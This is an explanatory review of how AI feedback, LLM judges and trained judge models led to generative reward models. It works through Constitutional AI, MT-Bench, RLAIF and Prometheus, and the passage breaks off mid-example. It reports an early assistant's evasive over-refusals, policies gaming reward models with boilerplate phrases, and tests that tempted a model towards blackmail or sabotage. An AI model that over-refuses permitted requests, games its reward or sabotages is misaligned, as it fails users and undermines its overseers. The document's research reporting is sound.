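# Precursors of generative reward models: AI feedback, LLM judges and critique-based reward models

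## Scalar reward models and the first AI feedback, up to 2022

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. AI developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several answers a language model has written. The standard design, the scalar reward model, outputs a single number with no explanation. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and its score comes from the words it writes or from the probabilities of those words. Researchers developed the generative design between December 2022 and October 2024, first by prompting language models to judge answers and then by training them to do so.

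### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model produces text by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. A model that continues text well does not necessarily answer questions well, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic remedy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. Next, people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on many such preference pairs. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.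 A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Developers usually build a scalar reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the values the rest of the network computes from the prompt and answer (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA 7B). Researchers also call such models "classic" or "discriminative".

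Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the preferred answer scores r⁺ and the other r⁻, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

With scores of 1.0 and 0.2, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the model had swapped the scores, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The probability and loss depend only on the gap, so scores of 11.0 and 10.2 would give the same values as 1.0 and 0.2.

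Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a second use for the trained reward model, called Best-of-N, which is to generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

A scalar reward model is a language model whose text-output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It therefore cannot work through a calculation before it scores a solution, or list an answer's faults. This rules out two techniques that can help language models with hard questions. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which often improves the answer. In self-consistency, it samples several chains of thought and averages the resulting scores or votes, which can improve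 the answer further.

### A test of AI judgement

In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a text-generating model's judgements in RLHF. Their paper, *Constitutional AI*, identified two problems with their earlier work. First, their RLHF assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers (paid online annotators) who labelled its training data had rewarded evasion. Second, RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise.

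*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* set out the training goals as a short list of principles, a "constitution", and used a language model to apply them. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness, but a model produced every label for harmlessness. The paper called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The plan could work only if language models could tell a better answer from a worse one, so the group tested that first. They already had 221 comparisons, each a conversation with two possible replies that the researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models now picked the right reply well over 90% of the time, which left little room to measure progress, so the group wrote 217 harder comparisons. Most of these tested for subtle kinds of harm, and some compared an evasive reply with a harmless and helpful one.

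Bai and colleagues compared two kinds of judge on the combined 438 comparisons. One was a scalar reward model trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels, which was counted as correct when it scored the better reply higher. The other was a language model that answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. Chain of thought significantly improved the accuracy of the larger language models, and sampling five chains of thought and averaging the probabilities they gave to each option improved it slightly more. The reward models trained on human labels still performed best, but the trend suggested to the researchers that language models larger than 52 billion parameters, the size used in their main experiments, would be competitive with them.

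That last step was an extrapolation. The test was also biased, because the researchers both wrote the replies and decided which were better, so high accuracy meant agreement with Anthropic's staff. This was arguably the right thing to measure, since the feedback model would be applying principles that the same staff had written.

### Stage one: critique and revision

Training began with an assistant that earlier RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost any request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the assistant to identify how that answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It responds with the critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. They then ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the assistant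 produces a reply that advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

The researchers then pair the original request with the rewritten reply in place of the first one. Since the result has the same form as the starting point, they can repeat the procedure. They did so four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Many of the principles were general and similar to one another, while others covered narrower questions, such as whether the reply suited young children or sounded like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples of both into its prompt.

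The prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a language model generated another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. Each prompt had four revised replies, about 731,000 in all. The group fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on these replies and on ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts, to keep it useful.

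Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a scalar reward model trained on human harmlessness labels. Scores rose with every round, though judging by eye, most of the improvement came from the first revision, and scores for pure helpfulness fell. They advise treating the rising scores with caution, because such models become less reliable at the high end of their range. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, but they kept all 16 because they expected more diverse replies to help the later reinforcement learning.

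The researchers also tested whether the critiques helped by having the assistant revise its responses without critiquing them first. Critiques helped small models, but improved large models' scores only slightly, if at all. When the researchers read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, they found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In one example, which begins with a question about shoplifting, the fourth critique objects that a frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children. The conversation doesn't involve any children, but the principle drawn for that round was presumably the one about them.

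This result is discouraging for the idea that written criticism improves judgement, but it is narrow. The experiment measured whether a critique led to a better rewrite when the rewrite instruction already named the faults to remove, so a large model had little need of a critique. The experiment did not test whether a critique helps a model decide which of two answers is better. The group kept the critiques in the main pipeline anyway because it thought they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

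### Stage two: from a multiple-choice answer to a soft label

The fine-tuned model from stage one then generated two replies to each red-team prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the two replies labelled (A) and (B), and one principle, again drawn at random, this time from a new set of 16. Under one of these principles, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the log-probability that the feedback model assigned to each option as the continuation.

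Suppose those log-probabilities are −1.2 for (A) and −2.1 for (B). Exponentiating gives 0.301 and 0.122. The two do not sum to one, because the model leaves some probability for other continuations, so the researchers rescale them:

$$p_A = \frac{0.301}{0.301 + 0.122} = 0.71, \qquad p_B = 0.29$$

The pair 0.71 to 0.29 is a soft label, which records both the option the feedback model prefers and the strength of that preference. The label comes directly from the model's next-token probabilities, so the model does not have to write out a verdict.

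Bai and colleagues then trained a scalar reward model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. (They call it a preference model.) With a soft label, the training loss weighs both possible outcomes:

$$-0.71 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.29 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss reaches its minimum when σ(r_A − r_B) equals 0.71, at a gap of 0.9. With a hard label of 1 to 0, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, because widening the gap always lowers it further. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The paper attributes this to calibration, because the feedback model's probabilities on the test comparisons roughly matched how often it was right.

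Chain of thought had helped in the test, but here it made the labels overconfident. For this variant the researchers used the helpful RLHF assistant as the feedback model, because it wrote better reasoning than a purely pretrained model, and had it think step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by stating which response was better. Once it had stated that (A) was less harmful, for example, the probability of (A) as the next token was close to 1, even in doubtful cases. Policies trained on these labels drifted toward extreme responses.

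As a crude fix, the researchers clamped the probabilities, first to a range of 20–80%, which helped slightly, and then to 40–60%, which helped more and which they used for the main results. Clamping may have helped because it shrinks the score gap that the loss trains the scalar reward model to produce between two replies, from about 3.9 for a label of 0.98 to 0.4 for a label of 0.60. But it also removed most of the gradation that made the labels soft. If nearly every raw probability was close to 0 or 1, then nearly every clamped one was 0.4 or 0.6, which recorded only which reply the written reasoning had favored.

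Averaging over several chains of thought would have produced soft labels without a clamp. Five samples that split four to one, for example, would give a label near 0.8. The paper used this averaging in its test, and it notes that soft labels from chain-of-thought judgements would require multiple samples per label. With 182,831 comparisons to label, the extra computation would have been considerable.

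The feedback model's reasoning was used only to produce the labels. The scalar reward model learned from the numbers alone, and during reinforcement learning it gave the policy a single score per reply, as in ordinary RLHF. The critiques from stage one were also left out of the fine-tuning data. Reward models that keep their critiques and use them when scoring did not appear until August 2024.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

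For the final evaluation, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which they chose between replies from two models at every turn. The group computed Elo scores from 10,274 of these choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful.

The model from stage one alone was more harmless than the helpful-only RLHF assistant, less harmless than an RLHF assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either. After stage two, the models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than all three, and at any given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the models trained on human labels. The variant with chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the variant without them.

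The models trained with AI feedback were also almost never evasive. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the assistant trained on human labels said it could not respond, while the one trained with AI feedback discussed racial bias in the justice system.

That contrast points to a weakness in the comparison. The researchers told the crowdworkers in this evaluation to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human labels behind the human-feedback model were collected earlier, under instructions that did not include this rule and probably encouraged evasion. That model was therefore trained toward one standard and tested on another, while the AI-feedback models started from revisions that were rarely evasive. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the change of instructions and suspect that it explains why the human-feedback model's harmlessness score fell late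 in training.

A separate measurement avoids some of this. The group trained a model to predict crowdworkers' harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to replies to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the assistant trained on human labels and both AI-feedback variants grew steadily less harmful during training. The safest conclusion is that a model's labels could replace human harmlessness labels. The experiment is much weaker evidence that they were better. Lee and colleagues compared the two sources more directly in 2023.

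Training for too long caused a different problem: policies became harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or ended most of their replies to such questions with boilerplate comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly said no, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. The paper describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking its goal once it is optimized too hard. Presumably such phrases earned high scores wherever they appeared, so the policy learned to use them everywhere. Since a scalar reward model returns only a number, the researchers had to find the pattern by reading the policy's output.

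They tried to fix this by changing the labels. They rewrote some principles to steer the feedback model away from replies that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and they found that using 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using a single one throughout. They judged the effect on the policy's replies by reading them and did not run a measured comparison. Still, AI feedback made the labels easier to revise. The group could edit a few sentences and run the feedback model again, whereas correcting the same fault in human labels would have required new instructions and another round of collection.

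Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The version published in January 2026 gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the previous one listed standalone principles. Claude uses it to write training data and to rank possible responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a step that closely resembles the revisions of 2022, in which Claude rereads a draft response alongside the relevant section of the constitution and revises the draft before it goes into the training data. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios that tempted it towards actions such as blackmail or sabotage, compared with about 1% when the step was included.

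## Prompted models as judges and as sources of reward, 2023

Bai and colleagues tested their AI judges on comparisons that the researchers had ranked themselves. In June 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared models' judgements with those of outside raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Multiple-choice benchmarks could not show which of two chatbots people would rather use, and collecting human votes was slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues therefore asked a strong language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to grade the chatbots' answers, an approach they called LLM-as-a-judge.

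### MT-Bench and three ways of judging

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel blog post about Hawaii so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers, and LLM judges compared the same answers.

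Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, A and B, writes a short explanation, and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, it writes an assessment of one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt for the judge to check answers against.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190, whereas single-answer grading needs only one judgement per answer. But single scores can miss small differences between two answers. In all three cases, the judge writes out its verdict and a program extracts it from the text. *Constitutional AI* had usually taken the preference from next-token probabilities instead.

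### Agreement with human raters

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. These are the figures for pairwise comparison on the opening questions:

| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The two columns differ so much because the first covers only comparisons in which both sides named a winner. Excluding ties removes about a third of the data: 484 of 1,343 votes for GPT-4 and humans, and 242 of 721 for pairs of humans. It also removes many of the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent, because the researchers ran it on each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Judging from the vote counts, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of the excluded comparisons.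 Because the 85% figure covers only the clearer cases, 66% is the better guide to how often GPT-4 would match a person on an arbitrary pair.

GPT-4's small lead over the humans doesn't show that it judged better than they did. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore beat a typical individual on this measure. Zheng and colleagues also computed how often the majority vote matched an individual rater, which they treat as the upper limit for any judge. Excluding ties, this was 90%, so GPT-4's 85% was about midway between a typical rater and that limit.

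Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when the gap was large. This matters for training, where both answers usually come from the same policy and may be similar in quality.

### Failures and remedies

To test for position bias, the researchers generated two answers to each opening question with GPT-3.5 and asked each judge to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 23.8%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first, even though the prompt told the judges to ignore the order. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called the first answer more detailed, then said the same of the other answer when the swap put it first.

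The test was deliberately hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between two answers from the same model. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and declare a winner only if the verdicts match. This doubles the number of judge calls and turns many comparisons into ties, but doesn't make the judge better at telling the answers apart. Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three example judgements in the prompt. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both orders 77.5% of the time, up from its rate without the examples, but its agreement with humans barely changed and the longer prompts cost four times as much. With GPT-3.5, the examples shifted the bias from the first answer to the second.

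To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items above the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. The paper's only remedy is telling the judge to ignore length, which the default prompt already did. The test covered only repetition, so a judge that does well on it could still overrate an answer padded with new but useless material.

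Judges also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that they could solve themselves. In one problem, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One assistant gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 listed the three amounts correctly, but gave their sum as $295 and judged the second assistant correct. Given the problem without the two answers, it reached the correct total of $280.

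They measured this failure on ten maths questions, judging each twice with the order of the answers swapped. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem step by step before grading reduced the failures to 6. But the candidate answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes copied their mistakes. When asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, it reproduced one assistant's faulty working almost word for word and arrived at 20 instead of 19.

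Reference-guided grading reduced the failures to 3 of 20. The judge first solved the problem without seeing the candidate answers, and the researchers then put that solution in the grading prompt. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, because a wrong reference could mislead it. The test had only ten questions, so the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance. Researchers later used reference solutions to build training data for generative verifiers.

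Zheng and colleagues did not settle whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) provides stronger evidence that some judges prefer their own answers. Specialist physicians and frontier models rated the same answers to medical questions, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

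### How reliable judges are now

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with MT-Bench's human votes 79–85% of the time, no better than GPT-4 did in 2023. This probably reflects the benchmark more than the judges, since the human raters sometimes disagree with each other and no judge can agree with all of them.

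They also report Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to kappa's correction for chance, but that can explain only part of it. With two equally common verdicts, correcting for chance lowers 85% agreement only to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The kappa figures apparently include ties. With three equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.48 means about 65% raw agreement, nearly the same as GPT-4's 66% with ties included in 2023.

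Progress is much clearer on questions with a right answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect. At the time, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance as a judge of these pairs. In Norman and colleagues' tests, which used a more lenient scoring rule, it scored 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%.

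Position bias now varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the first answer on MT-Bench. The rate differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The correlation between answer length and verdict was close to zero for every judge.

A judge that looks unbiased on one task can still be unreliable on a harder one. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6, which had shown almost no position bias on MT-Bench, picked the sound design in about 66% of individual trials, but picked it in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 picked it in both orders for 77.9% of the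 pairs. The benchmark leaves out pairs that were easy for several models, so these figures describe difficult judgements. They fit the pattern from 2023, when order mattered most for closely matched answers.

It is still useful to check a judge's verdict with the answers in both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' initial verdicts matched JudgeBench's labels on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers left the verdict unchanged. Where the verdict flipped, they matched on only 47–51%, which is about chance.

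### AI labels in place of human labels

In *RLAIF* (September 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether a prompted model could replace human labellers throughout RLHF. They began with summaries of Reddit posts, for which OpenAI had published about 92,000 human comparisons, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. Because the human and AI labels covered the same pairs, the comparison was cleaner than in *Constitutional AI*.

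The prompt contained the post, the two summaries and a description of a good summary, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers turned the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" into a soft label, as Bai and colleagues had done with (A) and (B). For the main summarisation experiment, they first had the model write out its reasoning and added it to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

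To counter position bias, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If the model gives a summary a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the summary's soft label is 0.6. If the model always gives 0.98 to whichever summary comes first, each summary gets 0.98 in one order and 0.02 in the other, so its label is 0.5. Averaging cancels a pure preference for position but keeps a preference based on content.

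The group trained a scalar reward model on these soft labels and used it to train a policy (RLAIF) based on PaLM 2 Extra Small. It trained a second policy (RLHF) using a reward model learned from the human labels. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each one's summaries 50% of the time.

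A later version of the paper added two dialogue tasks. On helpfulness, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 52% of the time, effectively a tie. On harmlessness, they rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Because they rated each reply only as harmful or harmless, a policy could do well by being evasive, which *Constitutional AI* had set out to avoid.

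Length explains some of the gain on summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, while the starting model's averaged 132. Correcting for length lowered the win rates over the starting model to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. It also lowered RLAIF's win rate against RLHF to 47%, so the two methods remained close. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 per comparison at GPT-4's prices, against $0.67 for a human label.

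### What made the labels better or worse

Larger models produced labels closer to the human ones. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8% and PaLM 2 Extra Small on 62.7%. Position bias probably contributed to the smaller models' lower agreement. When the two summaries were swapped, the largest model still chose the same position for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

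Lee and colleagues note that 78% compares well with the 73–77% agreement among the human labellers. The comparison probably favours the model, because they tested the model on pairs for which the human labeller had been relatively confident.

With the detailed prompt for summaries, chain of thought raised agreement only from 77.4% to 78.0%, a difference too small to mean much on a test of 2,851 pairs. Self-consistency, which averages the results of several chains of thought, made the labels worse. The 78.0% came from a single chain, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. To get varied chains, the researchers had to sample tokens at random, with a temperature setting that controls how often less likely tokens appear. Averaging 16 chains gave 76.2% agreement at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0.

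They suspect that random sampling produced poorer reasoning. In one example, a chain sampled at temperature 1.0 credited one summary with mentioning a cat's diagnosis when only the other did. The result doesn't show that averaging itself does harm, since that would require comparing 16 sampled chains with a single chain sampled at the same temperature. But using 16 chains instead of 4 made almost no difference, so averaging more chains would not have fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues had found a slight benefit from averaging five chains, on a different task and with different models.

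A reward model's agreement with human labels also did not always predict how useful it would be for training. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was 79.3% accurate and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet evaluators liked the resulting policies equally. Another reward model, trained on AI labels from a brief prompt without reasoning, was 77.9% accurate, but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the 74.2% model, 59% to 41%. Later work often compares reward models by this kind of accuracy, because measuring it takes much less computation than training a policy with each one.

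### Direct RLAIF

The September 2023 version of the paper mentions using the language model's judgements directly as the reward, without a scalar reward model in between, but only as an alternative that requires more computation. The December 2023 revision added an experiment with this method, called direct RLAIF.

The judge reads a post and one summary, with instructions to rate the summary from 1 to 10, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". The researchers read the probability of each possible score as the next token, rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one, and take the weighted average:

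$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i)$$

If the judge puts 0.5 on a score of 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, then

$$s = 7(0.5) + 8(0.3) + 9(0.2) = 7.7$$

The researchers then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. With a linear rescaling, 7.7 becomes (7.7 − 5.5)/4.5, or about 0.49. The average can differ even when the most likely score is the same. If the judge instead puts 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 6 and 0.2 on 5, the most likely score is still 7, but the average is 6.3.

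The judge here is itself a generative reward model, though like a scalar one it scores the answer without writing out any reasoning first.

Lee and colleagues compared direct RLAIF with standard RLAIF on summaries, using PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge in both cases. The policy was the same size, so they call the standard version same-size RLAIF. Evaluators preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Against the starting model, direct RLAIF won 74% of comparisons and same-size RLAIF won 68%.

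The paper suggests two explanations. Training a separate reward model on the judge's preferences may lose information that direct scoring passes to the policy. The reward model can also become stale, because it learns from a fixed set of answers and the policy's answers look less like them as training continues. A prompted judge doesn't depend on that set.

Position bias may also have contributed. PaLM 2 Extra Small chose the same position in both orders for more than half of the pairs, so many of the labels used in same-size RLAIF carried little information about quality. Direct RLAIF avoids position bias by scoring one summary at a time. If position bias was the main cause, a larger judge with less of it would gain less from direct scoring.

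A larger judge would also make direct RLAIF require much more compute, because direct RLAIF runs the judge on every answer the policy generates during training. Standard RLAIF runs the judge once over a fixed set of comparisons and then uses a small reward model.

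## Models trained to judge, October 2023 to early 2024

In 2023, most LLM judges were general-purpose models that followed a grading prompt, and GPT-4 was the best of them. But OpenAI could change GPT-4 without notice, which made results hard to reproduce, and using it to grade models of four sizes on 1,000 test cases could cost more than $2,000. In *Prometheus* (October 2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter open model to grade responses instead. They also wanted it to apply any rubric a user might write, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss.

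### The Feedback Collection

GPT-4 wrote almost all the training data, which the researchers named the Feedback Collection. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-4 four of them and asked for a new one. With paraphrases, this produced 1,000 rubrics. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, each with a reference answer deserving the top score of 5. For each of these 20,000 instructions, it then wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback explaining each score, which made 100,000 graded responses in total.

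The researchers chose a score first and asked GPT-4 to write a response that would earn it, so GPT-4 never had to decide what score a response deserved. This gave them exactly 20,000 examples of each score. They also told GPT-4 to match each response to the length of the reference answer, so that the new model would not learn to reward length. The method's weakness is that each label records the score the researchers requested, which the response might not deserve.

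Each training example has four inputs and two outputs. The table below summarises an example from a test set that the researchers built in the same way. The reference answer in the table is invented for illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. |
| Input: response to grade | An account that opens by calling photosynthesis a biochemical reaction and gives the formulas for water, carbon dioxide and glucose. |
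| Input: rubric | Can a non-expert understand the response? (A description of each score from 1 to 5 follows.) |
| Input: reference answer | "A leaf is like a tiny kitchen. It uses sunlight to cook water and air into sugar..." |
| Output: feedback | The explanation is decent, but the formulas and words such as "chloroplasts" could confuse a non-expert. A simple analogy at the start would have helped. |
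| Output: score | 3 |

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus by fine-tuning Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to write feedback explaining a score, then a marker, then the score. Prometheus was therefore a generative reward model trained specifically to judge.

### How well Prometheus judged

People scored 45 responses, each under a different rubric. Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 (1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none). With only 45 cases, the gap between Prometheus and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The test also left out maths and coding, where the researchers concede that GPT-4 was hard to beat. The raters preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. When they rejected Prometheus's feedback, it was mostly for being too critical, whereas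 they mostly faulted GPT-4's for being vague.

Prometheus did less well in larger tests that used GPT-4's scores as the standard. On MT-Bench, its scores had a correlation of 0.473 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.275 for GPT-3.5 and 0.952 for GPT-4's own scores from separate runs. On two other outside benchmarks, Prometheus's correlations were 0.466 and 0.467. These figures are lower than the human results would suggest, because two judges that correlate with the same human scores at 0.897 and 0.882 must correlate with each other at 0.58 or more. The 45 cases were probably easier to judge than the benchmarks as a whole.

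Prometheus did best on Feedback Bench, the test set built like its training data. It reached 0.860 even on rubrics absent from training, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues caution that a model fine-tuned on such data would naturally beat GPT-4 there. The "correct" scores were also the ones GPT-4 had aimed for when writing the responses, and GPT-4 often gave a different score when it graded them afresh.

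To find out which parts of the data mattered, the researchers retrained the 7B model without each part in turn. The table gives correlations on Feedback Bench, using rubrics seen in training, and on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions.

| Training data | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.457 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answers | 0.642 | 0.349 |
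| Without rubrics | 0.837 | 0.355 |

The drop from 0.860 to 0.668 is much stronger evidence for written reasoning than the tiny gain Lee and colleagues had seen with a prompted judge. But on Vicuna Bench the feedback added only 0.044, so much of its benefit may depend on test cases that resemble the training data. The reference answer mattered on both. It lets the judge compare two texts even when it could not solve the problem itself.

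Developers who train a policy rarely have a reference answer for every prompt, so Kim and colleagues left out the reference answers when they tested Prometheus as a reward model. They used HHH Alignment, a set of 221 comparisons that Bai and colleagues had found too easy for their own models in 2022. Prometheus scored the two replies in each pair separately and gave the reply that people preferred a higher score in 79.2% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for the Llama 2 model it was built on and 88.7% for GPT-4.

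Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie. When two replies tied, Kim and colleagues sampled new scores for both until one scored higher, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison with other reward models not quite fair. The results also don't show how often Prometheus could not separate the replies, because a pair that tied five times and split on the sixth attempt counted the same as a pair that split on the first. Direct RLAIF, two months later, largely avoided ties by using probability-weighted scores. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy with Prometheus.

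### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Prometheus only judged answers, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had one model both answer users and judge its own answers. Developers normally freeze a reward model after training it, so its quality limits what the policy can learn. Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model judging itself would get better at judging as it became a better assistant.

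"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, which it calls M0. For examples of following instructions, the researchers took 3,200 highly ranked replies from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked replies. The dataset had no written verdicts to serve as examples of judging, so they fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 replies and had it write a justification and a score for each ranked reply. They kept the verdicts whose scores matched the human order, which gave 1,630 examples of judging. Fine-tuning M0 on both sets produced M1.

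The judging prompt builds a score out of five by adding a point for each condition an answer meets:

1. It is relevant, even if incomplete.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly an AI assistant's reply, well organised and helpful.
5. It shows expert knowledge and fits the user's question with nothing superfluous.

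The model justifies its score in up to 100 words and then states the total. With this prompt, a model given no evaluation examples ranked 65.1% of reply pairs the same way people did. The figure fell to 26.6% with another five-point prompt, which described five levels of quality to choose from. A result that far below 50% suggests that the second prompt produced many ties and that ties counted as errors.

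One prompt shows how the loop works. Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. M1 writes four answers and scores each of them three times:

| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

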